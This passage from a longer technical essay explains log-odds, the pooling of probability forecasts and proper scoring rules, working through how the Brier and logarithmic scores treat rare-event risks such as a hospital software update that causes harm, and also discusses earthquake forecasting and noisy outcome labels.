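Arbital's own example in favour of log-odds shows the same problem. The guide compares a fall from 1% to 1 in a million with a fall from 11% to 10%. The two are nearly the same length on the probability scale, which Arbital considers misleading because "1 in a million" is a far stronger claim than "1 in 100". In log-odds the first fall is about 87 times as long, which reflects how much more evidence it would take. Yet the two falls prevent almost the same number of harms, about 10,000 each per million actions,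 so the log-odds scale is misleading about their benefit.

One reader of the guide called the scale "dangerously misleading" because an increase from 10^−100 to 10^−99 looks like one from 1% to 10%, although only the second would matter in practice. Another reader replied that the scale is meant to treat every tenfold increase alike, and that people must remember where they are on it before they make a final judgement. The reply is correct, but it implies that the size of a step in log-odds is not enough to settle a decision. Jaynes similarly says that the widget tester cannot use probability theory alone to decide when to reject a box, because that depends on the costs of mistakes and of further tests.

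### The chance of surviving AI

Yudkowsky believes that humanity will almost certainly not survive advanced AI, and he proposed measuring efforts to prevent this by how much they raise the log-odds of survival. A project that doubles a minute chance of survival seems to achieve almost nothing when measured in probability. But it adds about 3 decibels to the log-odds, as much as a project that raises the chance from 50% to 67%.

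Log-odds make it easier to compare how much people change their estimates when they disagree about the overall risk. Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of survival at 1% and an optimist puts it at 80%. After a research breakthrough, the pessimist moves to 2% and the optimist to 90%. The optimist's estimate has risen ten times as much in percentage points. In log-odds, the pessimist has moved by 3.1 decibels and the optimist by 3.5, so they roughly agree on how much the research helped.

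However, maximising average log-odds can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose one plan gives a 0.5% chance of survival. Another is equally likely to lead to a situation with a 0.1% chance or one with a 1% chance, which gives a better overall chance of 0.55%. But the second plan's average log-odds are −25 decibels, against −23 for the first, so a person who maximised average log-odds would choose the plan that makes survival less likely. If they already had the second plan, they would also prefer not to find out which situation they were in, because finding out would lower their log-odds on average. This happens because, for probabilities below one half, a fall in probability reduces log-odds by more than an equal rise increases them.

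Yudkowsky replied that log-odds are a guide for the short term, when people expect many later chances to multiply the odds further. He compared this to a gambler who stakes only a fraction of their money on each bet. Over the long term, he said, the aim is still the plain probability of survival. On that reading, using log-odds does not conflict with standard decision theory, but it is useful only if those later chances exist.

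*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* responds to Yudkowsky, who had called his approach "dying with dignity". It says that this framing is demotivating and would make its own author less effective at raising the log-odds of survival. It does not challenge the log-odds scale.

### Pooling several reports

Log-odds are also useful for combining several forecasters' probabilities. The simplest method, linear pooling, averages them directly. Logarithmic pooling averages the log-odds and converts the result back into a probability.

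Neyman illustrates the difference between linear and logarithmic pooling with a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, gives it a probability of 0.04% and splits the rest equally between the other two. A second expert does the same with the second bed. Together they have nearly ruled out two beds, but linear pooling gives the third bed only about 50%. Logarithmic pooling gives it about 95%, because it gives more weight to very low probabilities. Neyman adds that logarithmic pooling has typically done better than linear pooling on real forecasts.

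A single report of zero can make the logarithmic pool zero. Suppose three systems assess the hospital update and report risks of 1%, 1% and zero. The plain average is 0.67%. But the log-odds of zero are minus infinity, so the average log-odds are too, and the pooled risk is zero. The result would be the same if a hundred systems reported 1% and one reported zero. If one system reported zero and another reported 100%, the pool would be undefined. Neyman's definition avoids these cases by requiring every forecaster to give every outcome a probability above zero.

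Very small reported probabilities have a milder version of the same effect. If the third system reports 1 in a million, the logarithmic pool is about 1 in 2,100. If it reports 1 in a trillion, the pool falls to about 1 in 214,000, while the plain average remains at 0.67% in both cases. Giving the third system this much influence is reasonable if it has inspected the code and has strong evidence that the update is safe. It is a serious mistake if the system reports zero only because its output format has two decimal places, since a rounding error then sets the pool to zero despite the other two systems' warnings.

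Another weakness of averaging log-odds is that it averages evidence that should sometimes be added. In another of Neyman's examples, two experts predict the next toss of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value. Each has seen one toss land heads, and each reports a probability of two thirds. The pooled probability should be two thirds if they saw the same toss, but three quarters if they saw different tosses. Forecasters therefore often extremize the pooled probability, which means pushing it further from the prior.

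When events are rare, the combined risk depends heavily on the prior. Suppose two systems each report a 1% risk, and their evidence is independent both among harmful updates and among harmless ones. The correct way to combine the reports is to add both shifts in log-odds to the prior log-odds they started from. If the prior was even odds, each system's evidence lowered the log-odds of harm by about 20 decibels, and the combined risk is about 1 in 9,800. If the prior was 1 in 10,000, each system's evidence raised the log-odds by about 20 decibels, and the combined risk is about 50%. The reports are the same in both cases, so anyone who combines them this way needs to know the prior.

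### Rounding to certainty

A neural network that answers a yes/no question usually computes a logit, z, and converts it into a probability with the formula

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In exact arithmetic, the network's probability p is below one for every finite logit z. But computers store numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, the largest number below one is about 0.99999994, and anything much closer to one rounds to exactly one. This happens when the logit rises above about 17; at 17, the chance of being wrong is about 1 in 24 million. The exact threshold depends slightly on how the program does the calculation.

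The same format is much more precise near zero, where it can hold probabilities far below 1 in a trillion, so it matters whether a program stores the probability of harm or the probability of safety. Suppose a network estimates that an update has a 1 in 100 million chance of causing harm. The format can store that probability, but it rounds the corresponding probability of safety to exactly one. A program that stores the probability of safety and later subtracts it from one to find the risk therefore gets zero.

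In coarser formats, the problem affects ordinary risks too. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many AI systems use, probabilities above about 0.998 round to one, so a program that stored a 99.9% probability that an update is safe would record the 1 in 1,000 risk as zero. Programmers can avoid this by storing the logit instead. For the risk of 1 in 100 million, the logit for safety is about 18.4, which a 32-bit number can easily represent, and a program can add new evidence to it directly.

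## How proper scoring rules work

Storing a small risk precisely is of little use if the scoring rule rewards the forecaster for reporting a different number, as some rules do. One simple rule is to pay forecasters the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. Neyman describes a weather forecaster who believes tomorrow has a 70% chance of sun, a 20% chance of cloud and a 10% chance of rain. If she reports those figures, her expected payment is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54. If she reports that sun is certain, she has a 70% chance of receiving 1, so her expected payment rises to 0.7.

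For a yes/no event, a forecaster with credence p who reports q expects a payment of

p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1) × q

The expected score is a straight line in q, so the best report is one if the credence is above a half and zero if it is below. In the hospital case, a system with a credence of 1 in 10,000 has an expected score of about 0.9998 if it reports honestly and 0.9999 if it reports zero, so it does slightly better by reporting zero.

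The same rule can be written as a penalty equal to the absolute difference between the report and the outcome. Brehmer and Gneiting note that machine learning researchers use it under the name mean absolute error, even though the best report under it is always zero or one.

Squaring the difference solves the problem. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, show that 2 is the only power for which a system always does best by reporting its actual credence. For any power r above 1, the log-odds of the best report equal the log-odds of the credence divided by r − 1. If the penalty were the cube of the difference, a system with a credence of 1 in 10,000 would do best to report about 1 in 100. With a power of 1.5, it would do best to report about 1 in 100 million.

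### The Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores

A scoring rule is proper if no report has a lower expected penalty than the forecaster's actual credence, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher one. A rule that gives every report the same penalty is proper but not strictly proper, and it gives forecasters no reason to be honest. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines these terms for rewards, where higher is better, and reversing the sign of a reward turns it into a penalty.

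In 1950, Glenn Brier became the first to look for a scoring rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025). The table gives his rule and two others for a yes/no event, where s = √(q² + (1 − q)²).

| Rule | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | (1 − q)² | q² |
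| Logarithmic | −ln q | −ln(1 − q) |
| Spherical | 1 − q/s | 1 − (1 − q)/s |

To prove that the Brier score is strictly proper, weight the two penalties by their probabilities and rearrange:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster has no control over p(1 − p). The other term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so only the honest report, q = p, minimizes the expected score.

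For the logarithmic score, the expected penalty is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope as q changes is

(q − p) / (q(1 − q))

The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the expected penalty is lowest when q equals p. If the credence is exactly zero, the expected penalty is −ln(1 − q), which is lowest at a report of zero. Similarly, if the credence is exactly one, the expected penalty is lowest at a report of one.

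The spherical score divides the improper payment from the weather example by s. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) explains the score geometrically, using one arrow from the origin to (p, 1 − p) and another from the origin to (q, 1 − q). The expected penalty depends only on the angle between the arrows, which is zero only when q equals p.

### What a misreport costs

The cost of a misreport is the expected penalty for reporting q minus the expected penalty for reporting p. Under the Brier score, the proof above already contains the answer, (q − p)². Under the logarithmic score, the subtraction gives

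p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory of how far one probability distribution is from another. If someone believes that rain has a 30% chance and reports 50%, the cost is 0.04 under the Brier score and about 0.082 under the logarithmic score. The two figures are in different units, so they do not show that either rule is stricter.

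The same formulas apply to honest mistakes. If the true probability is 30% and a forecaster sincerely believes it is 50%, the expected loss is again 0.04 or 0.082. Neyman adds that this loss can measure the value of information. A forecaster who would have reported 50% but learns something that moves their credence to 30% expects to reduce their loss by that amount by changing the report.

The logarithmic score also has a financial interpretation. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) considers a gambler who can bet at even odds on a coin they know is biased. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the gambler's money grows fastest in the long run when they bet 20% of it on heads each time. It then grows by about 2% per bet, which matches the Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.020 between 60% and the bookmaker's 50%.

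The rules also differ in how they treat errors in opposite directions. If the true probability is 80%, the Brier score gives reports of 90% and 70% the same penalty, 0.01. The logarithmic score penalizes the overconfident report of 90% more, at about 0.044 against 0.026 for the cautious report of 70%. The spherical score penalizes the overconfident report less, at about 0.007 against 0.011. Machete proves that this pattern holds for any two errors of equal size on either side of the true probability, except when that probability is one half.

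### Savage's convex curve

The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that every proper rule for a yes/no event comes from a convex curve, which is one that bends upwards like a bowl. Call the curve φ and its slope φ′. If y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the penalty for a report q is

penalty = −φ(q) − φ′(q) × (y − q)

On a graph, the penalty is minus the height of the straight line that touches the curve at q, measured at the right-hand edge if the event happens and at the left-hand edge if it does not.

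The same graph shows why the rule is proper. If a forecaster with credence p reports q, their expected penalty is minus the height at p of the line that touches the curve at q. If they report p, it is minus the height of the curve itself at p. A strictly convex curve lies above every line that touches it, except at the point of contact, so any report other than p has a higher expected penalty. The vertical gap at p between the curve and the line is the extra expected penalty for reporting q instead of p, and it is called a Bregman divergence.

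For the Brier score, φ(p) is −p(1 − p). For the logarithmic score, it is p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), and its slope is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A forecaster who reports q under the logarithmic score therefore receives a penalty that is −ln(q/(1 − q)) higher if the event happens than if it does not. As q approaches 0, the slope goes to minus infinity, and the point where the line meets the right-hand edge of the graph falls without limit.

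MacKay points out that convexity also guarantees that learning more never worsens a forecaster's expected score. Suppose the chance of rain is 30%, and a barometer reading will move it to either 10% or 50% with equal probability. Without the reading, an honest forecaster's expected Brier penalty is 0.21. With the reading, the expected penalty is either 0.09 or 0.25, an average of 0.17.

### A collection of yes/no decisions

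In 1989, Mark Schervish published a representation that splits a proper rule into many yes/no decisions. This shows what a penalty measures, which Savage's curve does not show directly. The 2009 paper *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* traces the idea to work by Shuford and others in 1966.

In each decision, someone takes a precaution if the reported probability is above a threshold c. The loss is c for a needless precaution and 1 − c for failing to take a necessary one. Dividing the hospital's losses of 1 and 999 by 1,000 puts its decision in this form, with c = 0.001.

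The cost of a misreport follows in three steps:

1. For someone with credence p, the expected cost is (1 − p) × c with the precaution and p × (1 − c) without it. The difference is c − p, so the wrong choice costs the distance between c and p.
2. Reporting q instead of p changes the decision only at thresholds between p and q. At all the others, both numbers are on the same side.
3. If w(c) is the weight that the scoring rule gives to decisions with threshold c, the total cost is therefore

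cost of reporting q = ∫ (c − p) w(c) dc, from c = p to c = q

The formula also gives a positive penalty when q is below p, because c − p becomes negative and the direction of the integral reverses.

The Brier score has a constant weight of 2, so the integral is (q − p)². The logarithmic score has a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), so the slope of the expected penalty is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), as in the earlier proof. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) derives the Brier penalties in the same way. If the event does not happen, the needless precautions are those with thresholds below q, and integrating 2c from 0 to q gives a penalty of q². If it does happen, the missing precautions are those with thresholds above q, and integrating 2(1 − c) from q to 1 gives a penalty of (1 − q)².

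*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) connects the two representations by equating the weight at c with the second derivative of Savage's curve at c, which measures how sharply the curve bends there. The logarithmic curve bends more sharply towards both ends, while the Brier curve bends equally everywhere.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) checked the logarithmic weights numerically by simulating a betting game and measuring how far methods of combining forecasts fell short of an oracle. It calculated each shortfall twice, once from the logarithmic score and once by adding up the extra decision costs at all thresholds with the weights above. The two results agreed to four decimal places for every method.

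Any nonnegative weights give a proper rule if their total is finite away from the two ends, 0 and 1. Buja and colleagues show that the rule is strictly proper only if every interval of thresholds has some weight. If all the weight is at the hospital's threshold of 1 in 1,000, a system with a credence of 1 in 10,000 gets the same score if it reports zero, because both numbers lead to the same decision. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proves that clipping reports before scoring them makes a strictly proper rule only proper, because clipping removes all the weight outside the permitted range.

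The threshold representation also lets an evaluator score a system without seeing its probabilities. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) points out that the penalty at one threshold depends only on whether the reported probability is above or below it. For each case, an evaluator could pick a random threshold between zero and one, ask the system only whether its estimate is higher, and double the resulting decision cost. Averaged over many cases, this gives the Brier score.

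If one forecaster's reports lead to smaller losses than another's at every threshold, that forecaster scores better under every proper rule. More often, each forecaster does better at some thresholds, and the ranking depends on how the rule weights them. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that two proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so choosing a rule involves judging which decisions matter.

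### When the penalty is bounded

The weights also determine whether a penalty can be infinite. The worst report for an event that happens is zero, because it leads to no precaution at any threshold. Its penalty is the integral of (1 − c)w(c) from zero to one. The worst report for an event that does not happen is one, and its penalty is the integral of c × w(c) over the same range. The two penalties add up to the total weight, so both are finite exactly when the total weight is finite. The total weight can become infinite only through the weights on thresholds near zero or one.

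The Brier score has a total weight of 2, and its largest penalty is 1 whether or not the event happens. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty when the event happens is the integral of 1/c from q to 1, where q is the reported probability. Each tenfold reduction in q, such as from 0.1 to 0.01, adds 2.3 to this penalty, so it has no upper limit. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* quotes a description of the value judgement behind the logarithmic rule, which treats reporting zero for something extremely improbable as "an unforgivable sin".

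A strictly proper scoring rule can give an infinite penalty only for a wrong report of exactly zero or one. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) explain why in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*. If a report of 1% could lead to an infinite penalty, a forecaster with a credence of 1% would expect an infinite penalty for reporting it honestly, so honesty could not be their only best choice.

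Buja and colleagues describe a family of rules, named after the beta distribution, that includes both the Brier and logarithmic scores:

w(c) = c^(α − 1) × (1 − c)^(β − 1)

Setting α and β to 0 gives the logarithmic score. Setting them to 1 gives half the Brier score, and the halving doesn't change which report is best. Penalties are bounded whenever α and β are both above 0. When both are 1/2, midway between the two scores, the weight is 1/√(c(1 − c)), which grows like 1/√c as c approaches 0.

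That weight becomes infinite at zero, but its total does not. The integral of 1/√c from zero to a small number ε is 2√ε, which is finite and shrinks to nothing as ε does. The penalty for a report q is

arcsin(√(1 − q)) − √(q(1 − q)) if the event happens

arcsin(√q) − √(q(1 − q)) if it does not

and it never exceeds π/2, or about 1.57. The next table compares how much of each rule's weight is at low thresholds.

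| Rule | Largest penalty | Share of weight below 1 in 100 | Share below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 1 | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| Brier | 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| α = β = ½ | 1.57 | 6.4% | 0.64% |
| Logarithmic | infinite | not defined | not defined |

Thresholds below 1 in 10,000 have a share of the total weight that is 64 times as large under the intermediate rule as under the Brier score, and the intermediate rule's largest penalty is still finite. The logarithmic score has infinite total weight, so these shares are not defined for it.

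A bounded rule can concentrate on small probabilities much more than this. Buja and colleagues suggest choosing α and β so that the average threshold, α/(α + β), equals the decision threshold. For the hospital's threshold of 1 in 1,000, one choice is α = 1 and β = 999. With the total weight scaled to 1, the largest penalty is 0.999 for a harm reported as impossible and 0.001 for a harmless update reported as certain to do harm. These penalties have the same ratio as the hospital's losses. More than 99.99% of the weight is on thresholds below 1 in 100. However, reports of 10% and 50% receive almost identical penalties, so the rule gives a forecaster almost no reason to distinguish them.

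Heavy weight at the extremes also has a drawback when the forecaster is a simple statistical model that cannot fit every probability well. Buja and colleagues warn that fitting such a model with the logarithmic score, which has infinite weight at 0 and 1, can produce poor decisions at both extremes.

People can easily misjudge which errors an asymmetric scoring rule penalises most. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) use the beta family to score the chance of success that an AI agent states at each step of a task. They recommend setting α smaller than β to emphasise overconfident predictions of success, and they test α = 2 with β = 4. But by their own formulas, the largest penalty for predicting success and failing is then 1/60, half the 1/30 for predicting failure and succeeding. Putting more weight on low thresholds increases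 the penalty for giving a low probability to an event that then happens, which suits forecasts of harm better than forecasts of success.

MacKay gives an asymmetric rule for earthquakes. For a reported probability q, the penalty is q if there is no earthquake and q − ln q if there is one. The rule's weight is 1/c, whose total is infinite near zero but finite near one. The penalty for a false alarm is therefore at most 1, while the penalty for reporting zero before an earthquake is infinite. A forecaster who usually reports less than 1 in a million and raises the report to 1 in 10 gives up almost a tenth of their usual payment when there is no earthquake.

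### More than two outcomes

When a forecast has more than two possible outcomes, such as no harm, minor harm and serious harm, the logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that happened. The Brier score adds up the squared differences for all the outcomes, including those that did not happen.

MacKay shows the effect with an imaginary football match that Brazil wins. One person gave probabilities of 50% to a win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss. Another gave 55%, 45% and 0%. The second person gave the actual result a higher probability, so they have the better logarithmic score, with a penalty of 0.60 against 0.69. But their Brier penalty is slightly worse, 0.405 against 0.38, because they put 45% on a draw.

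A scoring rule is local if the penalty depends only on the probability given to the outcome that happened. With three or more outcomes, the logarithmic score is the only local rule that is strictly proper, apart from versions that multiply it by a positive constant or add a constant. To prove this for smooth rules, let f(x) be the penalty when the outcome that happened had a reported probability of x, and let f′ be its slope. Honest reporting minimizes the expected penalty only if moving a little probability from one outcome to another doesn't reduce it, so x × f′(x) must be the same for every outcome. With three outcomes, two of the probabilities can vary independently, so x × f′(x) must be constant for all x, which is true only of a logarithm. With two outcomes, one probability fixes the other, so the condition only links x to 1 − x, and many rules satisfy it.

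Locality therefore gives no reason to prefer the logarithmic score for a yes/no question about harm. With more outcomes, whether locality is desirable depends on how the forecast will be used. A hospital that prepares separately for minor and serious harm has a reason to care about both probabilities, although MacKay thinks it unfair to score people on the probabilities they gave to outcomes that did not happen.

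### Incoherent reports

A proper rule also gives a forecaster a reason to make several reports coherent, meaning that a single probability distribution could produce all of them. For example, if a system reports a 3% chance that an update causes serious harm and a 95% chance that it does not, the reports are incoherent because the two should add up to 100%.

Predd and colleagues prove that for any incoherent set of reports about finitely many events, there is a coherent set with a lower total penalty whatever happens. No other set of reports does at least as well as a coherent set in every outcome. The result holds for every continuous, strictly proper rule if the penalties are summed across events. Bruno de Finetti had proved it earlier for the Brier score, and Lindley had extended it to many other rules in a less direct form.

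Adding one percentage point to each report in the example gives 4% and 96%. Under the Brier score, the total penalty falls from 1.8434 to 1.8432 if serious harm occurs, and from 0.0034 to 0.0032 if it does not. The logarithmic score gives a slightly different correction, about 3.9% and 96.1%, which also lowers the penalty in both cases.

The proof treats each set of reports as a point in space. The coherent sets form a solid shape whose corners are the possible outcomes, and an incoherent set lies outside it. Moving an outside point to the nearest point of the shape brings it closer to every corner. Distance here means the rule's Bregman divergence, which for the Brier score is ordinary squared distance.

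The result allows extreme reports. A system that reports a probability of zero for serious harm and one for no serious harm is coherent. If the update causes no serious harm, the system's penalty is zero under both the Brier and logarithmic scores, so no other pair of reports can score better in every outcome.

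## How the Brier and logarithmic rules judge forecasts of rare events

A system that reports a zero probability of harm for every hospital update has a perfect score under both the Brier and logarithmic rules until an update causes harm. Since 1 in 10,000 updates does, reporting zero has an expected penalty, and its size depends heavily on the rule.

Under the Brier score, a wrong report raises the expected penalty by its squared distance from the true probability. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, a report of zero adds 0.00000001 and a report of 1 in 1,000 adds 0.00000081, which is 81 times as much. On average, a hospital that compared two systems by Brier score would rank one that calls every update perfectly safe above one that overstates the risk tenfold. Under the logarithmic score, the report of 1 in 1,000 adds about 0.00067 to the expected penalty, while a report of zero makes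 it infinite.

The table shows how much each report adds to the expected penalty over a million updates, compared with reporting the true probability.

| Report | Extra Brier penalty | Extra logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | infinite |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0098 | 362 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0081 | 140 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.0100 | 31 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.81 | 670 |
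| 1 in 100 | 98 | 9,489 |

The two rules use different units, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. A system that reports the true probability has a total Brier penalty of 99.99, and reporting any value between zero and 1 in 5,000 instead raises that total by at most 0.01%.

The Brier score therefore gives a system little reason to work out which updates are riskier. In the earlier example, forecaster A reported 1 in 10,000 for every update, while forecaster B separated the riskier database updates from the rest and so cut the hospital's losses by 81%. B's Brier penalty is 99.10, less than 1% below A's, but B's logarithmic penalty is 629, 38% below A's 1,021. The third forecaster, who rounded B's smaller figure down to zero, has almost exactly the same Brier penalty as B but an infinite logarithmic penalty. Neyman recommends the logarithmic score when it matters whether a probability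 is very low or extremely low, because this score gives an expert a reason to think carefully before reporting either.

### Jewson's argument against the Brier score

Comparisons like these led Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, to argue that meteorologists should stop using the score. In his example, an event has a probability of 1 in 10. A forecaster who always reports zero has an expected Brier penalty of 0.1, which is better than the 0.1125 for one who always reports 1 in 4. Jewson calls the forecast of zero a disaster, because the event refutes it about once in ten trials, while the other forecast is merely inexact. He finds the same pattern for a probability of 1 in 1,000, where zero beats 1 in 400. In his view, people intuitively compare probabilities by their ratio, whereas the Brier score uses their difference.

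Jewson would rank forecasts by likelihood, the probability that a forecaster's reports gave to the whole series of outcomes. For independent events, the logarithm of the likelihood is minus the total logarithmic penalty, so the two produce the same ranking. He claims that the forecast of 1 in 4 has a higher likelihood than the forecast of zero for every possible sample, but this is true only if the event happens at least once. In ten trials there is a 35% chance that it never does, and the forecast of zero then has the highest possible likelihood and receives no logarithmic penalty.

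Jewson appeals to intuition and accepts that his case cannot be proved mathematically. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, replies that the Brier score is strictly proper and that, of two wrong forecasts, it favours the one closer to the truth. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, so the two rules disagree only about which of two wrong forecasts is worse. Hoessly concedes that when probabilities are near zero or one, people may also care about the direction of an error, and that 1 in 4 may then seem the better forecast in Jewson's example.

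Under the Brier score, a forecaster whose credence is 1 in 10 does best to report 1 in 10, which answers Jewson's further claim that the score encourages forecasters to report very small probabilities or zero. But the problem does arise when a hospital has to choose between two imperfect systems, or when a system cannot state its credence. If the output format allows only whole percentages, a system with a credence of 1 in 10,000 does best to report 0% under the Brier score, which hides the risk, and 1% under the logarithmic score, which overstates it a hundredfold.

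Hoessly also warns against judging a model by the size of its Brier score alone, because the score depends strongly on how common the event is. In his simulations, a perfect model of who smokes had a typical score of 0.168. A model of osteoporosis that overstated each person's risk by 10 percentage points had a better score, 0.064, because osteoporosis was much rarer. Similarly, an average Brier score of 0.0001 on hospital updates does not show that a system forecasts well, because a system that always reports zero would have the same score.

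### Errors above and below the truth

Machete proved that the logarithmic score penalises a cautious error less than an overconfident error of the same size, and this also holds for rare events. Suppose the true probability is 1 in 10,000, and one system reports 0.5 in 10,000 while another reports 1.5 in 10,000. Their expected Brier penalties are equal. Over a million updates, the expected logarithmic penalty, relative to reporting the true probability, is about 19 for the lower report and 9 for the higher one. The spherical score penalises the lower report less, but for an event this rare the two penalties differ by only about 0.02%.

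The result changes if two errors are equal as ratios. Reports of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 are both wrong by a factor of ten, but the logarithmic penalties in the table are 140 for the low report and 670 for the high one. Even a report of 1 in a million receives a smaller penalty than a report of 1 in 1,000, because overstating the risk adds a small penalty to every harmless update, and almost all updates are harmless. A system would have to report less than about 1 in 22 million before its expected penalty exceeded that of reporting 1 in 1,000. The logarithmic score therefore heavily penalizes reports of zero or extremely close to it, but penalizes a risk estimate that is ten or a hundred times too low fairly lightly.

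Machete suggests choosing a rule according to whether overstating or understating the risk would do more damage. He recommends the logarithmic score for forecasts of drought in the UK, since water companies might fail to restrict use if a forecaster understates the risk. For extreme inflation he recommends the spherical score, because an overstated risk could cause panic buying. The second recommendation matters little for a yes/no forecast of a very rare event, because the spherical score then penalizes overstatement and understatement almost equally.

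### Ranking earthquake forecasts

Seismologists compare forecasts that consist almost entirely of small probabilities. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) tested how well different scores compare such forecasts. Nobody knows the true probability of an earthquake, so they simulated earthquakes from an existing five-year forecast for Italy and treated its probabilities as the truth. The forecast divides the country into 8,993 cells and gives each a probability of at least one earthquake of magnitude 4.95 or more. Most of these probabilities are very small. Each rival forecast multiplied all of them by a single factor, so the rivals ranged from one thousandth of the true probabilities to several times them.

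The Brier score ranked a forecast with every probability a thousand times too low above one with every probability four times too high. The logarithmic score reversed that order, but it would also have ranked the thousandfold underestimate first if the other forecast's probabilities had been ten times too high.

Serafini and colleagues also consider a single cell with a probability of 1 in 1,000. This is close to the estimated chance of a strong earthquake near the Italian city of L'Aquila in the days before one struck in 2009. For this cell, a forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than any forecast above 1 in 500.

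Serafini and colleagues mainly criticize a third method, the parimutuel gambling score, which treats forecasters as gamblers who share a pot. Each forecaster's reward depends on how their probability compares with the average of all the forecasts. They prove that the score is improper with three or more forecasters. If most forecasters overstate the probability of a rare event, someone who understates it takes a larger share of the pot in the many cells where no event occurs. Serafini and colleagues recommend the Brier or logarithmic score instead, because neither depends on what the other forecasters report.

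They base the choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores on how people will use the forecasts. If a probability above some threshold triggers a public alarm, overconfidence may put lives at risk, and they suggest that the logarithmic score is perhaps the right choice. They consider the Brier score suitable where overconfidence is less dangerous. This is reasonable if the main danger is a missed alarm and the threshold might be very low. But if the threshold is fixed at 1 in 1,000, neither a forecast of zero nor a forecast of 1 in 10,000 triggers the alarm, even though the logarithmic penalty when an earthquake occurs is infinite for the first and finite for the second.

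A later study of Italian forecasts, *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024), scores the expected number of earthquakes instead of the probability that any occur. It finds many suitable scores, but gives the Poisson score a special role where probabilities are low. MacKay's asymmetric earthquake penalty, described earlier, is closely related to the Poisson score.

### When one surprise decides the ranking

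*Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) points out that if a forecaster assigns a probability of zero to even one outcome that then occurs, their total logarithmic penalty is infinite, however good their other forecasts are.

Suppose one system reports the correct risk for 999,999 hospital updates but, through a formatting error, reports zero for one that causes harm. Another system reports 1 in 100 for all million updates. Under the logarithmic rule, the second system's total penalty is about 10,500 and the first system's is infinite, so the worse system ranks first. If the error had produced 1 in a trillion instead of zero, the first system's total would have been about 1,040, and it would have ranked first by a wide margin. In a record this long, a single error decides the ranking only if the reported risk is zero or extremely close to zero, and a lower limit on reports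 would prevent that.

Even a finite penalty can determine the overall score when there are few forecasts. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) warns that people learning to estimate probabilities may never recover the points lost on one very bad guess, and speculates that this could make them too afraid to give high-confidence answers. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) describes a similar problem with forecasts of continuous quantities, where a few outliers can lead the logarithmic score to favour models with wider spreads, even if those models are not the best for most locations.

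A single harm can decide which of two systems ranks higher under the Brier score as well as the logarithmic score, even though the Brier score keeps each penalty small. Suppose one system reports a 1 in 10,000 probability of harm for each of 10,000 updates, and another reports 1 in 100,000. Under both rules, the second system has the lower penalty if no update causes harm, but the first has the lower penalty if exactly one does.

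### Wrong labels

Errors in the recorded outcomes cause a different problem. Suppose about 100 of a million updates are harmful and 1 in 1,000 labels is wrong. Staff would record about 1,000 harmless updates as harmful, so the recorded frequency of harm would be about 0.11% instead of the true 0.01%.

In general, if a is the chance that a real harm has the label "harmless" and b is the chance that a harmless update has the label "harmful", then

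recorded probability = (1 − a) × p + b × (1 − p)

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves this formula for the general case where a and b can vary from one case to the next. If a and b are both 0.001 and p is 0.0001, the recorded probability is 0.0010998, so every strictly proper rule gives the best expected score to a report of about 0.11%. Almost all of the distortion comes from b, because there are so many harmless updates to mislabel. If b were zero and a stayed at 0.001, the best report would be 0.00999%.

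*Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) explains that a proper rule gives the best expected score to the distribution of the recorded data, which may differ from the distribution of what actually happened. The better forecast can therefore rank lower. A system that correctly reports 1 in 10,000 has a better expected score than one that reports 1 in 1,000 when labels are accurate, but with the faulty labels the second system does better under both the Brier and logarithmic scores.

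This error could lead the hospital to block updates that should go ahead, because a reported risk of 0.11% is just above its threshold of 0.1%.

If the error rates are known, anyone can recover the true probability by rearranging the formula:

p = (recorded probability − b) / (1 − a − b)

For rare events, however, the calculated risk is very sensitive to b. If the hospital believed that both error rates were 0.9 in 1,000 when they were 1 in 1,000, it would calculate a risk of 2 in 10,000, twice the true figure. If it believed they were 1.1 in 1,000, it would calculate a risk slightly below zero. Checking the roughly 1,100 recorded harms by hand would be more reliable, because about 1,000 of them are mistakes.

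### Luck and skill

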